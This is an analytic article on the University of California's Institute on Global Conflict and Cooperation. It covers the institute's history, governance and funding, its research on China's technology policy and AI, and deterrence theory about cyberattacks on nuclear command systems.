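# The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation: its work on AI, China and nuclear stability

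## How the institute was founded, how it is run and who pays for it

The University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) is a research institute on international security that serves all ten campuses of the University of California (UC). It is based at UC San Diego's School of Global Policy and Strategy and has a second office in Washington. UC founded it in 1983, after a faculty dispute over the university's management of two US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The institute has few employees and works mainly through affiliated scholars with posts elsewhere, who numbered 88 in March 2024 (IGCC 2024). It also awards fellowships, trains students and officials, and convenes unofficial talks on the security of Northeast Asia. It first worked on arms control and nuclear nonproliferation, and has since added China's technology policy,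 artificial intelligence, climate change and the state of democracy.

Much of this work draws on two ideas from nuclear strategy, deterrence and strategic stability. Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an adversary that it would lose more than it gained by acting. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. For example, if two rivals each keep part of their nuclear force on submarines that the other cannot find, a surprise attack that destroys every missile and bomber on land still leaves the victim's submarines able to destroy the attacker's cities. A first strike therefore gains nothing, and because both governments know this, neither needs to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Extra missiles would not change the result, so there is little reason for an arms race either.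 If both forces were instead kept on a few known airfields, whoever struck first might disarm the other, and in a crisis even a government that wanted peace would have a reason to strike quickly.

### The founding

UC ran both weapons laboratories under contract to the federal government. When the contract came up for review in 1981, the faculty argued over the university's links with them. According to IGCC, California's governor, Jerry Brown, and UC's president, David Saxon, agreed that the university should consider a unit to study peace and security in addition to the laboratories' work. A Special Committee on Global Security and Cooperation recommended the institute in March 1982. The committee wrote that the institute's research should concern "global situations sufficiently severe so as to threaten their escalation into large-scale war", with nuclear war the main case but not the only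 one.

This remedy gave the faculty members who had objected to the laboratories an institute for the study of peace, but left the laboratories under UC management. UC still has a part in the limited liability companies that operate Livermore and Los Alamos, according to the University of California's *Dr. June Yu appointed as vice president of UC National Labs*. The institute's first director, Herbert York, took office in July 1983. He was a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and had himself been the first director of Livermore, from 1952 to 1958. He had also been the first chancellor of UC San Diego and an adviser to five presidents. Under York, the institute concentrated on nonproliferation and arms control.

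UC approved IGCC as a multicampus research unit in 1985. Such units are meant to serve several campuses, and the faculty's Academic Senate reviews each of them every five years. *Five-Year Review of the Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation* (Horwitz, 2022), the Senate's most recent assessment, gives the 1985 date. The university was already using the term on January 28 of that year, in the press release *The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation has been awarded a grant* (UC San Diego, 1985), so either the approval came very early in the year or the university used the term before the approval. The grant was $300,000 over three years from the MacArthur Foundation, one of 25 that the foundation made to programs on international security. York planned to spend most of it on doctoral students, some of whom would go abroad for a year to a center for peace and security studies.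 IGCC had started its dissertation fellowship, now its oldest program, the year before.

### The directors

Five people led IGCC before Tai Ming Cheung took over in 2012, and Susan Shirk did so twice.

| Director | Years | What the director added |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert York | 1983–89 | Arms control and nonproliferation; the dissertation fellowship |
| John Ruggie | 1989–91 | Climate and environmental policy; research on multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many states under shared rules |
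| Susan Shirk | 1991–97 | The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, founded in 1993 |
| Stephan Haggard (interim) | 1997–99 | Held the post between Shirk and Cowhey; later a research director for democracy and global governance |
| Peter Cowhey | 1999–2006 | A similar dialogue for the Middle East; biological threats; trade and technology competition; support for programs on individual campuses |
| Susan Shirk | 2007–12 | Second term, during which Cheung built up the research on Chinese technology |
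| Tai Ming Cheung | 2012– | Great power competition, Chinese science and technology, defense innovation |

Shirk and Cheung both specialize in China, and together they have led the institute for about 25 of the 35 years since 1991. That largely explains why an institute charged with studying escalation into large-scale war is now known as much for its work on Chinese industrial policy.

Most of the evidence indicates that Cheung and Neil Narang, a political scientist at UC Santa Barbara, lead IGCC together as co-directors. Both staff profiles, IGCC's *Tai Ming Cheung* and IGCC's *Neil Narang*, give that title, as does a July 2026 program document for Narang, IGCC's *2026 PPNT Program Speakers* (2026). IGCC (2026) called Cheung "director" in a June news item about a panel in Washington, but this seems to be a loose use of his older title. The change came after March 2024, when IGCC still listed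 Cheung as director and Narang as one of five research directors.

Narang has a second job that bears on the institute's origins. UC National Laboratories' *UCNL Org Chart* (2025) lists him as interim associate vice president of the office through which UC oversees its three affiliated national laboratories. He also advises the director's office at Los Alamos, according to *Neil Narang*, a profile from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation.

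### Who decides

The research directors rank below the directors. Each looks after a subject and runs projects with a good deal of autonomy. A steering committee has one member from each of the ten campuses, one each from Los Alamos and Livermore, and a non-voting chair. IGCC says the committee advises the directors, links the institute to the campuses, and awards grants and fellowships. But it met once a year, and the Senate's reviewers concluded in 2022 that it did little beyond choosing the dissertation fellows. The director made most decisions on strategy and research.

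### The money

IGCC's most dependable income is a $1 million annual line in California's state budget, which began in 2018–19. The Senate reviewers wrote that permanent state funding had been "reestablished", so it had lapsed before then. During that gap, UC San Diego and Cheung's own grants paid much of the cost. The state money pays for salaries, workshops, fellowships, grants to the campuses and part of a summer course on nuclear policy.

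IGCC has to compete for the rest of its funding. Its sponsors have included the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy, the State Department and the Minerva Initiative, a Defense Department program for social science. Its partners also include private foundations such as Carnegie, Stanton and Smith Richardson. The figures Horwitz forwarded are for UC fiscal years, which end in June.

| Fiscal year | Outside funds | Funds from UC's central administration |
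|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $3,387,684 | not stated |
| 2018 | $4,050,427 | $1.07 million |
| 2019 | $2,596,474 | $793,000 |
| 2020 | $110,973 | none reported |
| 2021 | $943,517 | $1.1 million |

Outside funds fell by 97 percent between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2020. Little of this can be explained by the pandemic, since fiscal 2020 was two-thirds over when the pandemic reached California. The reviewers complained that IGCC had not explained the swings in either its central or its outside funds. Their own arithmetic is also flawed. They credited IGCC with $2 million a year from indirect costs, the overhead a university charges on research grants, but outside funds of every kind came to only $1.05 million for fiscal 2020 and 2021 together.

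It is also hard to tell which grants belong to the institute and which belong to affiliated professors. IGCC listed 20 external grants, most of which Cheung wrote without a co-investigator. It also counted a $3.7 million award from 2018 for research led by Shirk on great power competition. That money came from a UC program that distributes the university's income from managing Los Alamos and Livermore. It went to the scholars who had proposed the project, who could spend it as they saw fit, and the reviewers could not see why IGCC claimed it. Any total for what IGCC has raised should be read with the same caution, including the latest, $10 million in competitive funding between 2019 and March 2024, which IGCC did not break down by year. Even if that total is accurate, it could include little money for the largest plan of the period, a $9 million-a-year consortium for teaching economics and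 technology policy to military officers, which was before Congress when IGCC reported to the Senate.

Federal money has recently become less certain. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department in charge of nuclear weapons, had helped pay for the summer course on nuclear policy. In July IGCC (2026) reported a freeze on NNSA support that it had already won. Longview Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, gave money so the course could go ahead, and IGCC is trying to get the federal money restored. IGCC did not say when the freeze began, so it may or may not be part of the 2025 federal research cuts. It also did not name any grant that the government had ended outright.

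### The Academic Senate's review of 2022

In June 2022 the Senate's reviewers gave a "qualified" recommendation that UC renew IGCC for five years. They said the institute played a critical role in its field, citing nearly 400 publications in five years, 57 conferences, dialogues and workshops, and the State Department's choice of IGCC to build up long-term research on China's innovation policy. They thought the 28 dissertation fellowships, worth $686,000 in all, were a good use of money. They also considered Cheung a strong leader who had been instrumental in winning the state funds.

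The reviewers' main complaint was that IGCC was meant to serve ten campuses but was in practice a San Diego unit. Of the $2.12 million it spent in fiscal 2021, $1.92 million, or 91 percent, went through San Diego, and most of the dissertation fellows seemed to come from there. The reviewers also objected that the director made most decisions after only informal consultation, and they asked for a more formal process and an outside advisory board. They found the research "overly diffuse and broad-ranging", which made its effects hard to judge. They also made recommendations on diversity and undergraduate teaching.

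Some of this criticism was about IGCC's paperwork more than its conduct. The reviewers worked from annual reports, the institute's self-assessment and a meeting with its leaders, and they repeatedly wrote that something was unclear or unexplained. The spending at San Diego is harder to blame on poor reporting. Cheung had known of the problem for a decade. Clark reported in *Tai Ming Cheung Appointed New Director of UC Institute on Global Conflict* that he planned to build research partnerships with more UC campuses when he was appointed.

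The Academic Council, the Senate's executive body, was sterner than the reviewers. It asked IGCC to report on its progress after one year and advised the UC administration to consider disestablishing IGCC as a multicampus unit if that progress was unsatisfactory. The decision lay with the administration because the Senate only advises.

IGCC has since changed in several of the ways the reviewers wanted. By March 2024 it had an advisory board chaired by Jerry Brown, who was governor in 1981. It had also added a research director at UC Irvine, and Narang's later promotion put half of the directorship at Santa Barbara. The fellowships have changed the most. Of the ten dissertation fellows IGCC (2026) announced in September, one is at San Diego and the other nine are spread over six campuses. IGCC also pays for an annual conference of UC scholars of international relations. The conference met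 at Davis, Santa Barbara and Merced between 2023 and 2025, according to IGCC's *UC Conference Showcases New International Relations Research*. IGCC's support for it began in 2019 and was not a result of the review.

There is less evidence of change on the other complaints. In March 2024, three of the five research directors were at San Diego. A more recent research director, Aila Matanock, is also there. She works on political violence and previously represented Berkeley on the steering committee. The institute has not narrowed its range either. It listed seven research themes in 2024, from nuclear security to climate change, and the first of the five goals in its report on 2018–22 was to expand its research portfolio.

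The records of the Senate committee that led the review do not mention the one-year progress report. IGCC does not appear in the UC Academic Senate's *University Committee on Research Policy Annual Report 2022-23* or in the minutes of the committee's last meeting that year, the UC Academic Senate's *University Committee on Research Policy Meeting Minutes* (2023). IGCC may still have submitted the report, since the Council also wanted it sent to the administration's research office. The institute was awarding fellowships across the system in September 2026, which suggests that UC did not act on the warning. Other units have faced similar conditions. In 2023 the committee asked for an early second look at UC MEXUS, a unit for research with Mexico, and in 2025 the Council agreed to put a bioengineering institute on two years' probation, according to the UC Academic Senate's *University Committee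 on Research Policy Meeting Minutes* (2025). IGCC's current five-year period ends in mid-2027, so its next review is due this academic year.

### Sponsors and independence

IGCC grew out of unease about UC's ties to the weapons laboratories, which now help to pay for it. The laboratories support its postdoctoral fellowship in technology and international security and hold two of the twelve votes on its steering committee. One of its two directors is an official in UC's laboratory office. IGCC is open about these ties, and some are probably unavoidable for an institute that wants social scientists and weapons scientists to work together. But they leave it badly placed to give a detached answer to the question that led to its founding, which was whether a university should have such ties at all.

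On other subjects, sponsors probably influence what the institute studies more than what it finds. US military agencies sponsored the largest number of its projects in the years before the 2022 review, and many of the projects dealt with China. Sometimes a project is designed to serve the sponsor's purpose. IGCC's proposal to the State Department's intelligence bureau was for a $2.5 million program to help people in poorer countries "counter China's aggressive industrial and innovation policies". Scholars who take on that work have accepted, before they collect any evidence, that the policies are aggressive and should be countered.

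None of this shows that a sponsor has changed or suppressed a result. The Senate's reviewers reported no such case, but they counted publications, events and dollars and did not examine the research for bias. Tenured professors can risk displeasing a funder. Some of the work has also been unwelcome to a military, though not the one that provides funding. A study by Esteban Klor, an IGCC affiliate, found that the Israeli army's preventive demolition of houses was ineffective, and IGCC says the study had some influence on the Israeli Supreme Court's decision to limit the practice.

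The institute is more exposed to a loss of outside funding than its professors are. Outside money made up about four-fifths of its combined outside and central funding in fiscal 2018 and a little under half in fiscal 2021, when grants were scarce. The state's $1 million keeps the fellowships and a small staff going regardless of federal funding decisions. It did not cover the nuclear course in 2026, which ran because a private donor replaced the federal money.

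## China's technology drive and Tai Ming Cheung's techno-security state

IGCC's largest body of research is about how China develops technology that matters for its security, and whether China can overtake the United States. Cheung built it up through the Study of Innovation and Technology in China program. The Defense Department's Minerva Initiative paid for a five-year project within the program. The State Department then funded another large project, which Cheung led from December 2021 to June 2025 with Barry Naughton, a UC San Diego economist who studies China.

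The State Department project set out to map China's technology policy: where the money goes, how officials carry out plans, and which organizations and people matter. Its main research partners, according to IGCC's *China Science, Technology, Innovation, and Industrial Ecosystems*, were the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin and the Rhodium Group, a research firm. IGCC lists 29 related reports, papers, blog posts and interviews. The project also had partners in Latin America, Africa and South Asia, but no country in those regions appears in the titles, so the work for poorer countries has left less of a public record than the research on China itself.

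### How the researchers work

The researchers rely mainly on Chinese plans, leaders' speeches and announcements of institutional changes. China publishes less of this material than it used to, so the researchers often have to piece facts together from minor documents. For example, China has not published the membership of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that has directed science policy since 2023. Cheung (2025), in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, identified one member because the Ministry of Natural Resources had mentioned that its minister was on the commission. He used a report by Beijing's municipal science committee to estimate how often the commission met.

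This kind of inference can go wrong. In *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) expected China's leader, Xi Jinping, to chair the commission, with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as a deputy. A year later Chinese media revealed that Ding was in charge. The mistake hardly affects the argument, since Xi still has the final say. A bigger problem is that China classifies the details of its research consortia. One Chinese scholar whom Naughton and colleagues cite had to explain how the consortia work by describing the American moon program and a Japanese chip project. Plans and speeches are good evidence of what China's leaders want, but weaker evidence of what ministries and companies have done.

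### The techno-security state

Cheung's book *Innovate to Dominate* (2022) argues that Xi has turned China into a techno-security state. Cheung's IGCC brief *Inside China's Techno-Security State* (2022) defines such a state as an "innovation-centered, security-maximizing regime". It puts technology and defense first because its leaders see growing threats and because domestic groups that favor security influence policy.

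The argument begins with Xi's beliefs on taking power in 2012. In Cheung's account, China's situation had not become much more dangerous by then, but Xi thought it had. The collapse of the Soviet Union haunted him, and he worried most about threats from inside the country and the party. He therefore gave security at least the same rank as economic growth, and looked for policies that would serve both. Cheung describes five:

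- a stronger internal security apparatus;
- economic growth through innovation, directed by the state with support from the market;
- a military that can rival the best in the world by the mid-2030s;
- military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology, firms and resources between the civilian economy and the armed forces;
- protection of the economy against foreign disruption, which became urgent after the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018.

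Military-civil fusion is central to Cheung's thesis because it would let the same investment serve both growth and defense. Xi made it a national priority in 2015 and took charge of a new commission for it in 2017. The strategy that followed in 2018 is secret. In 2022, Cheung thought fusion had good prospects but had not yet had much effect, because China had kept its civilian and defense industries apart for so long.

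In 2023 Xi began to promote a policy that Cheung calls national strategic integration. It extends to strategic reserves, infrastructure and supply chains, and Cheung considers it "bigger, bolder, and broader" than military-civil fusion. He says very little is known publicly about how it works. The policy may be less new than it sounds, since Xi had called for an "integrated national strategic system" in 2017, and Cheung in 2022 described military-civil fusion as the means of achieving it.

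Cheung regards the United States as a techno-security state too, but one that works very differently. *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance* (Cheung, 2022) compares the two countries on five factors.

| Factor | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Central and top-down | Bottom-up and led by the market |
| How the state gets firms to take part | Orders and penalties, with some use of financial markets | Incentives, such as sharing costs |
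| Mixing of civilian and military institutions | Limited so far | Extensive, but the military has lost touch with many of the most innovative firms |
| Perceived threat | The United States, increasingly since the late 1990s | China, but only since the mid-2010s |
| Foreign technology | Absorbs it while trying to become self-reliant | Long had little interest in it, but now needs partners |

Cheung thought the result would depend on which country made better use of its strengths and limited its weaknesses, and he did not predict a winner. He also noted that the Chinese approach is inherently limited because central control can manage only a small number of high-priority projects.

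### The SAMI model

Cheung's SAMI model describes how China develops strategic technology. The letters first stood for selectivity, authoritarianism, mobilization, and imitation and innovation. He bases this early version on "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era program to build nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites.

China in the 1950s was poor, so the government paid for only a few projects, mostly for nuclear deterrence. Party leaders ran them directly. From 1962 they did this through a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, which could give orders to 26 ministries and 900 other bodies and take whatever people and materials the projects needed. Most of Chinese industry copied foreign designs, but the weapons scientists had to do original work because no foreign country would share the technology. China tested atomic and hydrogen bombs and launched a satellite between 1964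 and 1970, though it made few weapons.

Deng Xiaoping cut the funding to concentrate on economic growth. The model returned in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China's leaders responded with a program to develop anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons and stealth aircraft.

The Xi-era version replaces "selective" with "strong" and imitation with original innovation. According to Cheung, Xi's government now assumes that the world economy is breaking up, that a regional war is likely, and that China will permanently lose access to Western technology. The current model has four parts.

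Xi wants China to be a leading power in science and technology by 2035. Above all, this means being able to research, develop and produce the most important technologies without foreign help.

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which answers to the Communist Party, replaced four government groups. It sets strategy, chooses major projects and directs the national laboratories. More than ten provinces had their own versions of the commission by mid-2024. Cheung also notes that four of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022, a record share, had worked in the defense industry or managed the military's weapons programs.

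The state now mobilizes laboratories, universities and companies through consortia. It names a target, usually a product that China has to import, and makes one organization responsible for reaching it. That organization recruits the other members and may put parts of the work out to competition. There are about two dozen central consortia, all led by state-owned enterprises, and thousands of local ones. Naughton and colleagues describe a consortium for gallium nitride devices, which handle high power and high frequencies in phone networks and military equipment. Of its 21 members, 11 were companies, and only two of those were private.

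To promote original innovation, China is spending heavily on basic research and large scientific facilities, while continuing to absorb foreign technology. It is also trying to move more research from the laboratory into industry.

The change from "selective" to "strong" is harder to defend than the rest of the model. In 2022 Cheung still described Xi's approach as "selective authoritarian mobilization" and treated selectivity as a deliberate limit. The best evidence that the approach works comes from programs with very few goals, such as the bomb. Xi's planners have scores of priorities, and Naughton and colleagues ask how they will decide which come first. Zhejiang province alone planned 50 consortia between 2023 and 2027. The present commission has to divide the best people among projects that could all be considered urgent, whereas Zhou Enlai's could take them from everywhere else.

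### How far China has come

Cheung reports evidence on both sides. In 2018 a newspaper close to China's science ministry listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that other countries controlled, including semiconductors and the photolithography machines used to print them. By 2023, Chinese media counted only 14. The drop is encouraging for China, but it is weak evidence of progress because the media had an interest in reporting success. The count also gives high-strength stainless steel the same weight as photolithography.

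In a 2019 study, the Chinese Academy of Engineering found that China lagged behind the world's leaders in 15 of 26 industrial sectors, an unflattering result that makes the study more credible. The gap was widest in five sectors: integrated circuits, operating systems and industrial software, equipment for automated factories, aircraft engines, and farm machinery. According to a later assessment, China would be among the leaders in robots, civilian aircraft and several other fields by 2030 but would remain behind in all five of those sectors.

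China spent 2.6 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 3.45 percent in the United States and an average of 2.7 percent across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. China has more large scientific facilities than any other country, but Cheung thinks only a handful are world-class. He expects China to take another one to two decades to build a first-rate system for original research.

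Cheung's strongest evidence of success is the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China showed new nuclear missiles, hypersonic weapons, a laser for air defense and large uncrewed submarines. He reads this as proof that the defense industry is moving from imitation to invention. The parade does show that the industry can produce a wide range of advanced designs, but observers can learn much less from it about how well the weapons work or how many China can build.

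### The test of artificial intelligence

AI is a difficult case for Cheung's thesis. He names it as an obvious target for national strategic integration, but private companies have done the most to develop it.

In *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (2022), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued that China had treated AI as an exception. Ding considers AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and brings benefits only when those industries change how they work. A company that writes general software does not have the data of every hospital, bank and factory, so it has to work with them. Ding therefore expected a government that wanted to benefit from AI to favor open exchange over self-sufficiency, many firms over a few champions, and civilian customers over military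 ones.

He found China doing all three to some extent. Its 2021 five-year plan was the first to endorse open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. The science ministry's "national team" of AI companies grew from four in 2017 to 15 in 2019, and smaller firms could apply to join. The army bought some AI products and did some research, but the private sector did most of the work. The government also promoted Chinese alternatives to American programming tools, with little success. In a survey of 1,578 students and researchers in computer vision, over 70 percent of those with jobs in the field used PyTorch, Facebook's framework. Only 6.5 percent had used a Chinese one.

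The State Department, which aimed to counter Chinese policy, funded *China's Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development* (Ding 2023). The paper challenged the usual view of that policy, so the sponsor's aim did not dictate the findings. But nearly all of Ding's evidence predates October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Ding also warned that openness might conflict with the Chinese government's desire for control and security.

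In *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024), written for a series by IGCC and MERICS, Rebecca Arcesati found that the state was taking a larger role in AI development after the chip restrictions. It was connecting data centers and supercomputers into a national network so that developers could share scarce chips and buy computing power much as they buy electricity. Peng Cheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded in 2018, helped Huawei train language models on Huawei's own chips. A prominent computer scientist called for teams like those of "Two Bombs, One Satellite" to build a national AI model.

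Chinese companies and laboratories had produced 79 large models by May 2023, and many later ones built on Meta's open LLaMA model. Arcesati doubted that rivals would readily share their computing power, and saw a risk that competing agencies would waste money on badly planned data centers. Her evidence fits Cheung's model better than Ding's does, but it mostly concerns chips and computing power, the inputs that the United States had restricted.

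The best-known Chinese success then came from a private company, the little-known DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025), an interview with the IGCC fellow Jimmy Goodrich, discusses what this meant for competition with the United States. Goodrich has since cited tests in which R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on scientific tasks at one-thirteenth of the cost. In a conversation for the Hoover Institution, however, he named a weak private sector and a lack of venture capital among China's main limitations. DeepSeek shows that a private Chinese company can overcome those limitations, but one company's success is not enough to show that they are gone.

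AI for science is a better example of the state and researchers working together. Goodrich (2026), in *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy*, traces the idea to the mathematician E Weinan, who coined the term in 2018. The science ministry and the national science foundation turned it into a national program in 2023. In one project, engineers used AI simulations to cut the preparation time for a fusion reactor experiment from several days to half an hour. Goodrich cites a European Commission study that found China ahead of the United States and the European Union in AI-driven research, but also a January 2026 study in which heavy use of AI led to less original papers and fewer follow-up studies. The state expanded something that scientists had started, which differs from the top-down direction in the SAMI model.

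Political control could be a further handicap. Eddie Yang raises this concern in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, a blog post in IGCC's *Future of AI* collection. The government has sometimes loosened its controls when they threatened growth. Arcesati notes that in 2023 China's internet regulator softened its draft rules for generative AI, probably to help Chinese developers. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders think the country's technology and economy are.

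By late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. An April estimate in Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek's V4 three to six months behind. Private companies have therefore kept China close to the front without a central project like the one that built the bomb. The state matters more in chips. In 2014 it set up a national chip fund, which had 139 billion yuan in its first phase, according to MERICS, and it still considers AI chips an area where China lags. This suggests that Cheung's model explains China's chip policy much better than its progress in AI. The lag in chips does not prove that state direction failed, because governments tend to step in where a country is already behind.

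The state's role in AI may also be growing. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the party's central planners now treat artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) as a top priority. If so, AI policy could come to resemble the SAMI model more closely than it did when Ding and Arcesati wrote.

### The costs of central control

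Some of the strongest objections to the Chinese approach come from a 2023 paper that Cheung co-wrote. Naughton and colleagues concluded that China would lose a great deal by putting security ahead of other research goals, withdrawing from international science and making less use of market incentives. They doubted that Xi's government had a coherent strategy, because it wanted every kind of innovation at once and would not face the trade-offs. Basic research was one of the areas that suffered. The government had promised to raise it to 8 percent of research spending by 2025, but its share fell from 6.5 to 6.3 percent in 2022. Officials had also stretched the definition of basic research to include more applied work.

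Reorganization has not reliably fixed such problems. A 2018 reform was meant to stop the science ministry from managing research projects directly, but ministry officials kept interfering in grants, and the 2023 reform had to address the same problem.

The paper also gives the best reply to its own criticism, which is that China's leaders care more about security than efficiency and so may be satisfied with a wasteful system that gives them the weapons and technologies they want. The authors thought such a system was most likely to succeed in fields that respond to steady spending, such as quantum computing and space. They expected more trouble with advanced chips, which depend on foreign suppliers and markets. The weapons at the 2025 parade and the continuing lag in chips both fit that forecast. Cheung's 2025 report says much less about this waste, and is better as a description of what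 China is attempting than as an estimate of what it will achieve.

Ding raises a different objection in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, that the contest over invention may be the wrong one to watch. He argues that a general-purpose technology makes a country richer and stronger when it spreads through the economy, and that China is poor at spreading it. He points to regulatory obstacles and the limited use of earlier digital technologies. China's leaders seem to have accepted part of this argument. Their proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan include an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into every sector, as Kong and Li (2026) explain in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*. It is unclear whether businesses will use it well. Ding's objection has less force for weapons, since a new missile can change the military balance without spreading through the economy.

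### Cheung's advice to Washington

Cheung recommends that the United States spend more on research and create a science and technology body with a cabinet-rank head. His model is Vannevar Bush, who helped direct American research during the Second World War. He argues that the White House science office is small and junior, and that responsibility is scattered among competing departments. He does not want Washington to copy China's party-led system.

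The case for more research funding is the stronger of the two. The United States still spends a larger share of its economy on research than China, but the gap is narrowing, and the Trump administration proposed a 22 percent cut in federal science funding for fiscal 2026. Cheung's university system depends on such funding, but the spending figures support his argument.

There is less evidence for creating a new department. China's experience shows that a powerful science ministry can misdirect research as well as coordinate it, and the United States gained its lead in AI without one. Washington can also coordinate particular programs through existing departments. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which brings several of them together to promote AI in scientific research.

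## Deterrence, AI and nuclear stability

IGCC began by studying nuclear weapons, and some of its scholars now study whether deterrence still works when states can also attack satellites and computer networks or use AI. The institute itself led a large project on deterrence across different kinds of weapons, but it had no evident role in a well-known 2019 collection on new technology that one of its scholars helped edit. It has published little on AI and nuclear weapons.

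### The Cross-Domain Deterrence project

Cross-domain deterrence means using threats in one domain, such as trade or cyberspace, to deter actions in another, such as land or space. The United States does this when it warns that it might answer a crippling cyberattack with military force. Governments have long made such threats. The term dates from the end of George W. Bush's presidency, when American officials worried about attacks on military satellites and networks, according to *Cross-domain deterrence* (2019), a book edited by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay.

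The book came out of a project that Gartzke, a political scientist at UC San Diego, and Lindsay, then at the University of Toronto, were running by 2014. The Defense Department's Minerva Initiative funded the project. *Cross Domain Deterrence* (Barnes, Bahney and colleagues, 2016), a report from Livermore, says IGCC led it, and the Cross-Domain Deterrence research group's *Welcome to the "Cross-Domain Deterrence" Blog!* (2014) also gives IGCC as the group's home. But the Cross-Domain Deterrence Project's website lists Gartzke's Center for Peace and Security Studies as the San Diego partner and doesn't mention IGCC. Gartzke's center probably took over from IGCC at some point.

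Livermore's main task was to simulate how states bargain. Each simulated actor would give its own weight to goals such as influence, information, low cost and a low risk of conflict. Each action would score differently on those goals. Launching satellites, for example, provides information but costs a lot. After every move, each actor would update its own satisfaction and its guess about everyone else's. By August 2016 the simulation was still a design, and the project's main contribution was its theory. Livermore had spent a year trying to hire a postdoctoral researcher for the work, then assigned it to a new staff scientist who would spend half his time on it.

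Gartzke and Lindsay's central claim is that some means of coercion are better for winning a fight and others for warning a rival not to start one. Warships, for example, let a country fight far from home. But because a fleet can sail anywhere, rivals find it hard to judge which places its government would defend. Troops stationed on an ally's border are less flexible, but they leave rivals with less doubt that the government would defend that ally.

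Adding options can therefore make a threat less clear. A government that can respond with sanctions, a cyberattack, warships or missiles may leave its rival expecting the mildest response. Gartzke and Lindsay think more options help if deterrence fails, because leaders have something to try before nuclear war, but they do not think more options necessarily make deterrence less likely to fail.

### Hacking a rival's nuclear deterrent

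*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016) applies this idea to a case in which two means of coercion interfere with each other. It deals with cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The *Journal of Cybersecurity* published the paper in 2017, and the project's Minerva grant helped pay for it.

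Most weapons become less useful once an enemy knows about them and can prepare, but nuclear missiles lose little of their usefulness because no defense can stop all of them. The Soviet Union could therefore parade its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Both superpowers knew roughly what the other could do, which made it easier for them to agree that war would be a disaster.

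Cyberattacks depend on secrecy because the victim can fix a flaw once it knows about it. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws within weeks of its discovery. A state that has disabled a rival's nuclear command and control therefore cannot use this advantage as a threat, because the rival has no reason to believe the claim without proof and will repair the system if it gets proof. As a result, the rival enters the crisis overestimating its deterrent.

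An example with invented numbers shows the danger. Suppose a state would gain 50 by attacking its rival, but would lose 100 if the rival retaliated. At first both governments put the chance of retaliation at 90 percent. An attack is then worth 50 − (0.9 × 100) = −40, so the state does not attack. It then secretly disables much of the rival's command system, which cuts the chance of retaliation to 30 percent. An attack is now worth 50 − (0.3 × 100) = +20. The rival still believes the value is −40, so it expects the attacker to back down and refuses to compromise. The attacker also refuses, because it now expects to gain from a war, and deterrence fails.

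In this example, an attack is worthwhile for the attacker if the chance of retaliation is below 50 percent. If both governments put that chance at 90 percent, the attacker would back down. If both put it at 30 percent, the rival would have good reason to make concessions. War becomes likely because the attacker's estimate is below 50 percent and the rival's is above it.

The outcome also depends on whether the victim notices the break-in and can repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay set out six cases, including false alarms.

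| What the victim detects | If there was no break-in | If there was a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war, because the victim overrates its deterrent |
| A break-in that it cannot repair | The other side can bluff, or the victim may fire before it loses its weapons | The attacker can demand concessions, or the victim may fire before it loses its weapons |
| A break-in that it repairs | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

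They thought a crisis between a strong cyber power and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, would be the most dangerous. The United States would be tempted to break into North Korea's networks in case of war, and North Korea would be less likely to notice. They were less worried about the United States and Russia, since both defend their networks well.

The argument is mostly deductive, because governments classify the evidence that could test it. The closest precedent is CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War program known from documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer. Its plans included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to submarines. If genuine, the documents show that military planners took the idea seriously, but not that anyone tried it in a crisis.

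One objection is that such an attack would be very hard to carry out. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that it is difficult to get remote access to these systems, although he thought most nuclear states had some ability to attack them. An attacker also cannot fully test its software on the real target. If the attacker in the example thinks its software has only an even chance of working, the chance of retaliation is 60 percent, halfway between 30 and 90 percent. An attack is then worth −10, so a cautious government would not attack.

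The rival might also suspect it had been hacked and lower its estimate. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could make nuclear states more careful, but they expect real victims to underestimate the damage.

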